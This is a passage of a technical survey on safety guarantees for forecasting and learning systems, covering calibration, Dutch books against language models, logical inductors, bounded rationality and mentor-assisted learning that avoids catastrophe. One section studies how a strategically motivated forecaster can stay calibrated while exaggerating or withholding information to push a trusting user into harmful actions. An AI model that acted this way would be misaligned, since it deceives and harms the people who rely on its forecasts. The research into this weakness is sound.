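A forecaster who always states the long-run frequency is perfectly calibrated, but acting on such forecasts can cause avoidable harm. Suppose 0.9% of actions are certain to cause harm and the rest are completely safe. Given a constant forecast of 0.9%, the user with the 1% threshold acts every time and causes 90 harmful outcomes in every 10,000 actions, for an average profit of 0.1. If the forecaster could tell the two kinds of action apart, the user could cause no harm and make an average profit of 0.991.

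Foster and Vohra's randomised forecaster doesn't even need to know the long-run frequency. Hart explains this by imagining a game against a rainmaker who decides the weather, perhaps at random. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could announce the chance of rain each day. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomise in a finite zero-sum game can guarantee the same result without knowing the opponent's strategy. So there must be a single forecasting strategy that is calibrated against every rainmaker. It uses only the past record and requires no understanding of weather.

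A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a system understands its subject. But it still protects the decision maker, because the regret theorem holds however the forecaster achieved its low error. Someone facing the 1% decision will earn at least what they would have earned by never acting, minus 100 times the calibration error.

Guarantees about prediction sets have the same gap. A prediction set is a list of outcomes that should contain the true one with a stated probability, say 90%. A system can achieve exactly 90% average coverage with useless sets, by listing every possible outcome nine times out of ten and no outcome the tenth time.

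One response is to require forecasts to be informative as well as calibrated. *Calibeating* (2022) separates a forecaster's expertise from its calibration. Its method corrects the calibration errors in someone else's forecasts as they arrive, while keeping the information they contain. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm for yes-or-no events that does this at the best possible rate and is also calibrated.

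The gap is more serious when the forecaster has its own aims. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study how such a forecaster would best use a small permitted calibration error to influence someone who trusts it. In a common case, the forecaster cares only about the other person's action, and it exaggerates at both ends of the scale and stays calibrated in the middle.

In the 1% decision, suppose there are 100,000 forecasts and the permitted calibration error is 0.001. A strategic forecaster that wants people to act can use all of this permitted error on 20,000 actions with a true risk of 1.5%, reporting each risk as just under 1%. Each action loses 0.5 on average, so the forecaster can cause a total loss of 10,000, the most that the regret theorem allows.

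The problem remains even when the permitted error is zero, because the forecaster can still withhold information. Suppose the forecaster knows that 10,000 actions have a risk of 1.5% and another 10,000 have a risk of 0.4%. If it reports 0.95% for all of them, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the user acts every time. The user then earns 1,000, compared with 6,000 if the forecaster had reported each action's actual risk.

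## Theorems on coherence: betting losses and limited reasoners

Coherence depends only on how a forecaster's probabilities fit together, so unlike calibration, it can be checked before any outcomes are known. De Finetti proved that stated odds are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them, meaning no set of bets at those odds that is certain to lose the forecaster money. Almost no real forecaster is exactly coherent, so a safety argument has to establish how much a slightly incoherent forecaster can lose.

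### Sure loss as distance from coherence

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a graded form of the theorem, which they went on to apply to fifteen language models. A bettor may take either side of any bet at the forecaster's odds, as long as the stakes (the amounts that the bets pay out) total at most one dollar. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $E_i$ and $b_i$ the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if $E_i$ happens in outcome $j$, and 0 otherwise. Then

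$$\max_{b}\,\min_{j}\,\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)\;=\;\min_{\pi}\,\max_i\,\big|\pi(E_i)-p_i\big|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all probability distributions. The left side is the profit that the bettor can guarantee. The right side is the distance from the stated odds to the nearest coherent odds, counting only the event with the largest gap.

Suppose some coherent distribution is within $d$ of the stated odds on every event. If that distribution were the true one, the bettor would earn at most $d$ per dollar staked on average, and a guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average profit. The rest of the proof, that the bettor can always guarantee a profit per dollar equal to the distance to the nearest coherent odds, follows from the duality theorem of linear programming.

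In one of their examples, a language model forecasts a stock's return on the next day, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. It assigns a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they total only 0.7833. The bettor buys a bet on each narrow range and sells one on the wide range, where each bet pays a third of a dollar if it wins. The purchases cost 26.11 cents and the sale brings in 27.22 cents. If the return lands in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third of a dollar and owes the same amount on the bet they sold. If it lands elsewhere, no bet pays out. The bettor keeps 1.11 cents in every case. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, each 0.0111 away from the model's figure.

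This is a rate, so a bettor who could stake a million dollars at these odds would be sure to win about \$11,100. The rate also depends on which questions the auditor asks. Adding questions can only raise it, so a low rate from a short list is only a lower limit on the system's incoherence.

A system with a low rate of betting losses can still lead to bad decisions. In the earlier choice with the 1% threshold, acting earns 1 if it is safe and loses 99 if it is harmful. Suppose the system gives a 0.5% chance of harm when the user asks about harm, but a 98.5% chance of safety when the user asks about safety. A bettor could buy a one-dollar bet on each outcome for 99 cents in total and collect a dollar, a sure gain of one cent on two dollars of stakes, or half a cent per dollar staked. The first answer puts the chance of harm below the threshold, so the user should act, but the second implies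 a 1.5% chance of harm, so the user should hold back. If the second answer is right, a user who asked the first question and acted on the answer loses 0.5 per action on average, a hundred times the betting rate.

Making the answers agree would not necessarily help. A system that answered 0.5% and 99.5% would be coherent, and its user would lose exactly as much. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme case, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and against whom there is still no Dutch book.

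### When becoming less incoherent helps

Philosophers have studied degrees of incoherence for decades, because people are never fully coherent either. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, measure incoherence by dividing the sure loss by the amount one side invests in the bets, so the result depends on which side is used. Suppose someone gives a coin a 0.2 chance of heads and a 0.2 chance of tails. A bettor buys both one-dollar bets for 40 cents and is certain to gain 60 cents. If a side's investment is the most it can lose on each bet, added across the two bets, the bettor has invested 40 cents and the other person \$1.60. The sure loss is then 150% of the bettor's investment, 37.5% of the other person's, and 30% of the two dollars staked. Two rates of incoherence are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

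In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel asks why anyone who cannot be coherent should try to get closer to coherence. Konek (2022) sets out her answer in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* and tests it on this coin. Moving both probabilities straight towards the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, steadily reduces the sure loss. It also makes the forecasts more accurate, with the sum of the squared errors falling from 0.68 to 0.50 whichever way the coin lands. So a person who knows nothing else about the coin has good reason to make this move.

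Konek objects that people usually do know something else. Suppose the coin really has a 0.2 chance of heads, and the person must choose between a cautious option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and a bold option that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The bold option is better whenever the chance of heads is below a third. Here it is worth 4.6 on average, and the cautious option is worth 3.8. The person might base the choice on either of the two stated probabilities.

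| Stated chances of heads and tails | Sure loss per dollar staked | Choice based on the figure for heads | Choice based on the figure for tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.30 | Bold | Cautious |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.15 | Cautious | Cautious |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | Cautious | Cautious |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | Bold | Bold |

Moving straight to 0.5 and 0.5 makes the one right decision wrong and never corrects the other. Moving towards 0.2 and 0.8 reduces the sure loss just as fast, keeps the right decision and eventually corrects the wrong one. Konek concludes that vulnerability to Dutch books is a sign of a defect but a poor measure of how well beliefs guide action. He would measure practical value with scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, such as squared error. He proves that if the rules for accuracy and for practical value are similar enough, some path towards coherence is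 guaranteed to improve both.

Reducing incoherence does not guarantee better accuracy if the forecasts move in some other direction. Someone who switches from 0.2 for both heads and tails to 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails becomes perfectly coherent, but if the coin lands tails, the squared error rises from 0.68 to 1.62. Babic objects more generally that comparing the rationality of incoherent agents depends too much on luck. The standard rule for learning from new evidence also does not apply to incoherent starting beliefs, though *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) extends one of the main arguments for that rule to cover them.

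A developer could make the system that answered 0.5% and 98.5% coherent by moving both answers to the nearest coherent pair. The stated risk would then be exactly 1%, the point at which the user is indifferent. This would remove the sure loss, but also any sign of which answer was right.

### A standard for reasoners with limited computing power

Coherence is also out of reach because it requires knowing all of mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a logical truth, and the laws of probability require anyone to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A bookmaker who knows one more theorem than a forecaster can therefore construct a Dutch book against the forecaster. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues instead limited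 the bookmaker's computing power in their work on logical induction.

Their criterion describes a market in mathematical claims:

1. Each day, a slow deductive process publishes more theorems, as a community of mathematicians might add checked proofs to a database.
2. The reasoner posts a price between zero and one dollar for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true.
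3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a computer program whose running time on day $n$ grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$. It can see all prices so far, and its orders must vary continuously with them.
4. The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true. A plausible world is any assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far.
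5. A trader exploits the reasoner if its net worth never falls below some fixed floor in any plausible world, and yet has no ceiling.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents this as one answer to how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day could be down \$4.50 on day 9. From day 10, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth is \$5 and rises by 50 cents a day without end, which means the trader exploits the reasoner. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost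 \$5 and are worth at least \$10 once the theorem appears.

The continuity condition handles sentences that refer to their own prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Buyers profit below that price, and sellers profit otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the reasoner no safe price. If the trader's orders change continuously with the price, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

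Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all the permitted traders, limits each to a budget, and combines them into a single fund. The $k$-th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars has weight $2^{-k-b}$ in the fund. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the fund gains almost nothing, whatever is true. The other traders can lose at most two dollars of the fund's money, so no trader can get rich unless the fund does.

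These weights also show how loose the guarantee is. If the fund never gains more than a dollar in total, the proof limits the $k$-th trader with budget $b$ to a gain of $3\times2^{k+b}$ dollars. The limit for the twentieth trader with a budget of \$10 is about \$3.2 billion. Because this limit is finite, a gain of that size does not count as exploitation.

### What follows from being unexploitable

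The proof of each good property of a logical inductor shows that if the property failed, some simple trader would make money forever.

For instance, prices converge. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60. It would earn at least 20 cents per cycle, and its risk would be limited because it would never hold more than one share.

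The prices also become coherent in the limit. If a proved theorem stayed at 90 cents, a trader could buy it every day and make 10 cents each time. If A and B cannot both be true but "A or B" cost more than A and B together, a trader could profit by selling "A or B" and buying A and B separately, as in the stock example.

Logical inductors become coherent in the limit, and they also learn patterns before the proofs are found. Suppose a fast program writes out a sequence of theorems whose proofs take ever longer to find. Whenever the price of the $n$-th theorem on day $n$ was below, say, 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof and start again. So the day-$n$ price of the $n$-th theorem must approach one dollar, however far off its proof is.

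Calibration follows in a similar way. If the reasoner priced infinitely many sentences near 80 cents and only 70% of them were true in the long run, a trader who sold shares in them would collect 80 cents a share and pay out 70 cents on average. To limit its risk, the trader has to wait until earlier sentences are settled before selling many more.

The unbiasedness result goes further than calibration because it covers any subsequence of occasions that a fast program can select from the prices, as long as the selection varies continuously with them. A user who acts when a stated risk is below 1% selects occasions in nearly this way, except that the sharp threshold makes the selection discontinuous. The result therefore resembles decision calibration for a very large class of users, though it holds only in the limit.

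| Property | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Consistent axioms, and a deductive process that eventually rules out every world inconsistent with them | Limiting prices fit a probability distribution |
| Belief ahead of proof | A fast program generates the theorems | The price of theorem $n$ on day $n$ tends to 1 |
| Consistency between related claims | Fast programs generate groups of claims, and in each group exactly one is provably true | The prices of group $n$ on day $n$ tend to a total of 1 |
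| Calibration | A fast program generates the sentences, each has a proof or disproof, infinitely many prices fall in some range, and the share of true ones settles | That share lies in the range |
| Unbiasedness | As for calibration, on any subsequence a fast program can pick out continuously from prices, and either the average bias settles or each answer is computable in time for the next forecast | The average bias tends to zero |

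Calibration guarantees depend on when the forecaster learns the outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true or false together, depending on a digit of π too remote to predict, so the right probability for each is 50%. But each cluster, once complete, makes up about 90% of the record so far. The share of true sentences therefore swings forever between at least 90% and at most 10%, and a forecaster who gives the right probabilities looks badly miscalibrated on most days. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this problem because it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A system that makes thousands of related forecasts before learning whether any was right doesn't get that feedback, so its record may reveal very little about its quality.

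### What the criterion permits

A logical inductor can have terrible prices for any finite length of time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if its prices on finitely many days are replaced with any others, the result is still a logical inductor. It could price every sentence at zero for the first million days. This is roughly because a finite stretch of bad prices can lose only a finite amount, and the criterion prohibits only unlimited losses. If a system is deployed for ten years and sets new prices each day, the criterion places no restriction on any of its roughly 3,650 sets of prices.

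A theorem on how fast prices converge would solve this problem, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general one can be useful. Suppose someone had a formula that gave, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, and likewise for every other level below a dollar. They could then decide whether any sentence is provable:

1. Start searching for a proof.
2. Meanwhile, check the sentence's prices after the days that the formula gives for 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on.
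3. If a proof turns up, the sentence is provable. If a price is ever too low, it is not.

One of the two always happens, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to a value below one dollar. But no algorithm can decide provability for every sentence, so no computable formula of this kind exists.

This result concerns all sentences at once, and usable rates may exist for narrower kinds of question. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how the speed of convergence depends on the reasoner's computing time. For now, no one has proven a limit for logical inductors comparable to Hedge's bound on extra mistakes.

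The criterion also permits unlimited losses to traders that compute for longer than polynomial time. This exemption is reasonable when the opponent is a random bookmaker, but worrying when it is a more powerful AI system.

### From beliefs to actions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. Using those probabilities to pick the action with the highest expected payoff fails, because the agent needs probabilities for what would happen if it took other actions, and bets about an action it never takes are never settled. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore uses only the rewards an agent actually receives.

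Ordinary regret does not suit this purpose, because it compares the agent's reward with what other actions would have paid. They show this with a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent picks option A. A pays $1/4+p/2$, and B always pays $p/4$ more than A. An agent certain to pick A earns 0.75, but its regret is 0.25, because B would have paid 1. An agent certain to pick B has no regret, because both options pay the same, but it earns only 0.25, the lowest possible reward.

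In their theory, a hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent likewise picks an option and states an estimate of its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent is rational relative to a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often by taking the option it recommends. On those tests, the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

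The agent may ignore an attractive hypothesis only if that hypothesis has a record of earning less than it promised. Without promises, an agent could justify bad behaviour with unfair tests, for example by trying a good policy only in rounds where every option is poor and concluding that the policy earns little.

The central theorem is that the agent earns at least $L$ on average in the long run if there is always an option that pays at least $L$ and a fast program can identify it. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises $L$. The promise is always met, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least $L$, and since the agent does not overestimate on average, it must earn at least $L$ on average too. It follows that nobody can make the agent lose money on average in the long run by offering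 it a series of losing trades, provided it can decline them. Like the results on logical inductors, the theorem holds only in the limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for options whose payoffs are random or unpredictable to the agent. The agent learns to earn at least the average payoff of such an option. So if one option pays a binary digit far into the expansion of π and the other pays a guaranteed 0.6, the agent learns to take the 0.6 without calculating the digit.

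Guarantees against other agents are weaker. When two of these agents play each other, each is guaranteed at least what it could secure against the worst possible opponent, but almost any outcome that meets this minimum is possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can learn to cooperate, but the criterion does not require it.

### The price of testing

Oesterheld and colleagues build their agent around an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose wealth until they can no longer bid. Each hypothesis therefore also receives a small allowance every round, so that it can be tested again. The allowance for any one hypothesis must add up to infinity over time, while the average total handed out per round must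 shrink to zero.

Their example of a suitable allowance is $1/(n\,i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. A larger allowance, $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$, also meets the conditions. Two simple problems provide a comparison. In the first problem, the first hypothesis on the list promises and delivers 0.3, and the tenth promises and delivers 0.5. In the second problem, the first hypothesis always promises 1 but delivers 0.2, and the second promises and delivers 0.5.

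| Allowance | Rounds before the agent first tries the better, tenth hypothesis | Tests of the false promise in a million rounds | Reward lost in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(n\,i^2)$ | About 6 trillion | About 45 | About 13 |
| $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ | About 250 | About 6,600 | About 2,000 |

The first agent loses almost nothing by following bad advice, but it takes trillions of rounds to find a good strategy that was tenth on its list. The second finds that strategy quickly but keeps returning to the false promise, though it still loses only 0.2% of a unit per round. Both agents satisfy the same theorem. A developer who wants a guarantee for an actual deployment has to choose the allowance and the order of the list without guidance from the criterion.

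Testing a hypothesis means taking the action it recommends, so the figures assume that no test does lasting harm. The agent must also use slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could recommend an action other than the agent's choice and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it. The guarantee therefore cannot cover every strategy as complex as the agent.

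### Sure loss and expected utility

Oesterheld and colleagues do not base their criterion on maximising expected utility, and they leave open whether a modified version could also guarantee coherent beliefs. Their agent still resists attempts to extract money from it. This is relevant to a dispute in AI safety. Some writers have argued that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, because otherwise it would be open to sure losses.

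Johan Gustafsson makes the philosophical case in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in London, even if the London job comes with a \$1,000 bonus, but prefers London with the bonus to London without it. The agent might swap London with the bonus for Paris, and then Paris for London without the bonus. It would lose the bonus without ever making a swap it objected to. An agent that maximises expected utility can compare any two options, so it never loses the bonus this way.

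In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley replies that the agent can keep its gaps in preference and still avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, it would refuse the second swap. Gustafsson's argument excludes the rule by assuming that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, not on what the agent has passed up. His argument therefore depends on whether rationality requires this assumption. Avoiding this loss doesn't require it, because an agent that remembers the options it turned down can follow Thornley's rule instead.

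John Wentworth and David Lorell responded in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with such gaps in their preferences would often gain by committing in advance to a policy that fills them in. That would be a reason to expect capable agents to drift towards utility maximisation, but it does not prove that they must. De Finetti's theorem does not prove it either, because it applies to the odds an agent states and not to its preferences.

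## Theorems on irreversible mistakes

Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that learns by trial and error, which is too dangerous if a single action can cause an irreparable catastrophe. In that case, a learner needs a different kind of guarantee and some other source of safety, such as a mentor it can ask for help.

### Average risk and total risk

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet, is $1/(t+1)$. The risk falls towards zero, and so does its average over all rounds. But the chance of surviving $T$ rounds is

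$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34\times\cdots\times\frac{T}{T+1}=\frac{1}{T+1}.$$

After 1,000 rounds, the average risk per round is about 0.65%, and the chance of having survived is one in 1,000. After a million rounds, the average risk falls to 0.0013%, but the chance of having survived also falls, to one in a million.

If the risk is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, the chance of survival is $(T+2)/(2T+2)$, which decreases toward one half as $T$ grows. The outcomes differ because risks of $1/(t+1)$ add up to roughly $\ln T$, which grows without limit, while their squares never add up to more than 0.65. In general, if the risks over all rounds add up to $S$, the chance of survival is at least $1-S$ and at most $e^{-S}$. To survive a million rounds with 99% probability, a system therefore needs a total risk of about 0.01, or an average of one in 100 million per round.

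Vanishing average regret does not keep the chance of a fatal mistake low. With 10 experts, Hedge's regret bound allows it to make 107 more mistakes than the best expert in 10,000 rounds, or 1,073 more in a million. If Hedge makes all of these extra mistakes and each has a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of survival is 34% after 10,000 rounds and about one in 48,000 after a million, even though the average regret is ten times smaller by then.

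### Why trial and error fails

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if entering it forces regret to grow in proportion to time. In one example, an agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action A. If it ever takes B, it earns nothing from then on, whatever it does. In a second environment, A and B swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can expect to lose at least half of all possible reward in one of the two, as with the first-round trap in the proof about policy regret.

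Most theorems in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that no action has permanent effects, or that the agent returns to its starting point after each attempt. Others compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap then has zero regret by this measure, because no available action would do better. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter.

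In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and a colleague prove that an agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability one, under an assumption about how dangerous the real environment is. The agent can rule out that an untried action is better only by trying it, so it never stops taking risks. They propose an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor, and they guarantee only that its performance will approach the mentor's.

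### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the survival arithmetic into the definition of regret. In each round the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The payoffs multiply instead of adding up. If the mentor's policy is $\pi$, regret is

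$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi(x_t))\;-\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

If the mentor would survive the whole period with probability 0.99 and the agent survives with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average per round, to go to zero as $T$ grows. They also want the agent to ask the mentor for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

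The agent has to draw conclusions about inputs on which it hasn't asked. The paper therefore assumes that knowledge transfers between similar inputs. For some constant $L$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If the agent faces $x$ and copies what the mentor did for $x'$, the extra risk is at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, in the worst case the agent becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as $T$ grows, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

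Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, the agent asks 1,000 questions, and $L=1$. In each section, the risk of the wrong action rises from zero at the edges to one in 20,000 in the middle, for an average of one in 40,000. The agent asks nothing in at least 90% of the sections, and in those it is wrong about half the time. That makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, but the risks add up to about 11, so the agent's chance of survival is around one in 77,000.

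The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of wrong predictions an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when the learner is told the right answer after each round. Some simple classes have an infinite Littlestone dimension. For example, if the mentor operates on every patient whose tumour is wider than some unknown threshold, an adversary can force errors forever by choosing widths close to the threshold. Such classes are still learnable if the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated, and the theorem also covers this case.

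The algorithm combines Hedge with a check for unfamiliar inputs:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor, and use the answer to update Hedge's weights on a finite set of policies that approximates the class.
2. Otherwise, let Hedge pick a policy and see which action it proposes.
3. Look for an earlier input close to this one for which the mentor took the same action.
4. If there is one, take the action. If not, ask the mentor.

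Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. If each input consists of $n$ numbers, the total regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the fraction of rounds with a question like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, apart from logarithms and constants. Ignoring those, reducing the extra risk to 1% and the questions to 10% of rounds takes $10^{4n+2}$ rounds, which is a million for one number, ten billion for two, and $10^{42}$ for ten. Almost all real inputs consist of more than ten numbers, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but gives no useful figure for a real system.

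### When the mentor assumptions hold only approximately

The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it implies safety only if the mentor is safe. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk per round has a 37% chance of surviving a million rounds, and an agent that does equally well has no regret. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is no such mentor, it may be better not to build the application.

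Small errors in the similarity assumption do more damage. Suppose copying the mentor's action from a similar input carries an extra risk of 0.001, however close the two inputs are. If each input is a single number and the constant factors are one, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes in a million rounds, so the extra risk adds up to 0.1. Over a billion rounds it makes about 1,000 mistakes, the extra risk reaches 1, and the guarantee is meaningless. The total risk grows with the length of the deployment instead of shrinking as it should. If the assumption fails completely, so that any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent must make no mistakes, which the paper proves is impossible even for some learnable classes.

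The policy class can also be slightly wrong. If its best policy disagrees with the mentor in 1% of rounds, the agent may make 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds. In the same setting with $L=1$, each mistake can carry a risk of up to 0.0001, so the total risk can again reach 1.

### Actions that change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and the mentor's performance is measured on the inputs the agent encountered. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent must also earn a high reward, actions determine which situations arise next, and there are no resets. Regret now compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts separately. If the mentor's first move leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever and the agent's leads to one that gives 0 forever,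 the agent's regret is $T-1$.

They prove that an agent can keep this stricter regret sublinear while asking in a vanishing fraction of rounds, even with infinitely many possible states. The central step is to treat a departure from the mentor's course as the catastrophe. If the agent's actions rarely lead to a different next state than the mentor's would, the agent's future looks almost the same as the mentor's. When the two diverge, the agent can lose at most one unit in each remaining round. An algorithm whose total regret in the catastrophe model is at most $R$ for every possible payoff function therefore has a regret of at most $(T+1)R$ here.

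Sublinear regret offers more protection in this setting than it did for Hedge, because an agent that falls into a trap loses reward in every later round. Suppose the mentor gets a reward of 1 per round, and the agent has probability $p$ of entering a trap that gives no reward in the first half of $T$ rounds. The agent's regret is then at least $pT/2$. When each state is described by one number, the regret bound grows like $T^{3/4}$, so over a million rounds $p$ can be at most about 6%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But an agent that enters a trap 100 rounds before the end loses at most 100 units of reward, however terrible the consequences are after the last round. The same algorithm satisfies a bound on total risk, which covers these late disasters.

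Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. When each state is described by ten numbers, cutting average regret by a factor of ten takes $10^{22}$ times as many rounds. The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, so in effect it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. When each state is described by two numbers, the agent may meet about 10,000 unfamiliar states in a million rounds. If the detector misses one in a thousand of them, the agent acts alone about ten times in situations where nothing limits the harm a mistake can do.

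Detecting such shifts is one of the two core questions in Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Researchers have studied the problem a good deal for image classifiers but less for agents, where he thinks the dangers are greatest. How well current agents can detect that they are about to fail is an empirical question.

### Doing nothing instead of asking

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, which always gives a reward of zero. The agent can either abstain or commit to a policy that it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower bound. The agent knows that committing is worthwhile on familiar inputs and that the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between inputs. It learns this reward only by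 committing.

An agent that commits in the first round without checking how unfamiliar the input is can have infinite expected regret. Suppose committing yields a reward of $1-L\,d$ at distance $d$ from the familiar case, and very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Then the expected loss from the first commitment is also infinite. Many standard algorithms begin this way, by trying every option once.

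An agent that meets only unfamiliar inputs has no safe way to learn about them. Suppose there are $T$ rounds and every input lies at distance $T$ from the familiar case. Committing might give a reward of 1 everywhere, or it might give $1-LT$ on these inputs, and the agent's knowledge is consistent with both. With $T=1000$ and $L=1$, a single commitment could lose 999 units, while abstaining in every round could forgo 1,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm achieves sublinear regret in this situation.

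Learning is possible between these extremes. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, an agent can define a trusted region around the familiar case and commit only inside it, except where past results show that committing is harmful. The trusted region is larger for longer horizons, because a larger mistake is tolerable over a longer run. Expected regret is then sublinear, though the number of rounds needed again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

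Small violations of any of the three assumptions can have large effects. If the reward drops sharply somewhere inside the trusted region, one commitment there can lose more than all the gains, since losses have no limit. If the inputs drift away from the familiar case over time, the problem begins to resemble the one in which learning is impossible. Abstaining may not be completely safe. A surgical robot cannot simply stop halfway through an operation, and if doing nothing carries a one in 10,000 risk of disaster each time, an agent that abstains 10,000 times has a 63% chance of disaster.

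### Kosoy's programme and the adviser

A central goal of Kosoy's research programme, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) reviews, is to prove regret bounds that hold in a world with traps. She argues that if the reward represents what people want, a regret bound also guarantees alignment, because it limits how far the system can fall short of the best it could do for them. This is a substantial claim when the system cannot see the true reward and has to learn it from people. She wants proofs because humanity may get only one attempt, and because without a theory it is hard to know whether we can learn anything about strong systems from experiments on weak ones.

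Her answer to traps is to let the system delegate. In any round it can hand the decision to an adviser, who might be a human operator, and observe what the adviser does. The adviser has to meet two conditions. They never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state they take an optimal action with a probability above some minimum $\epsilon$. The system starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It then works as follows:

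1. At the start of each interval, pick a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and plan to follow the best policy for it.
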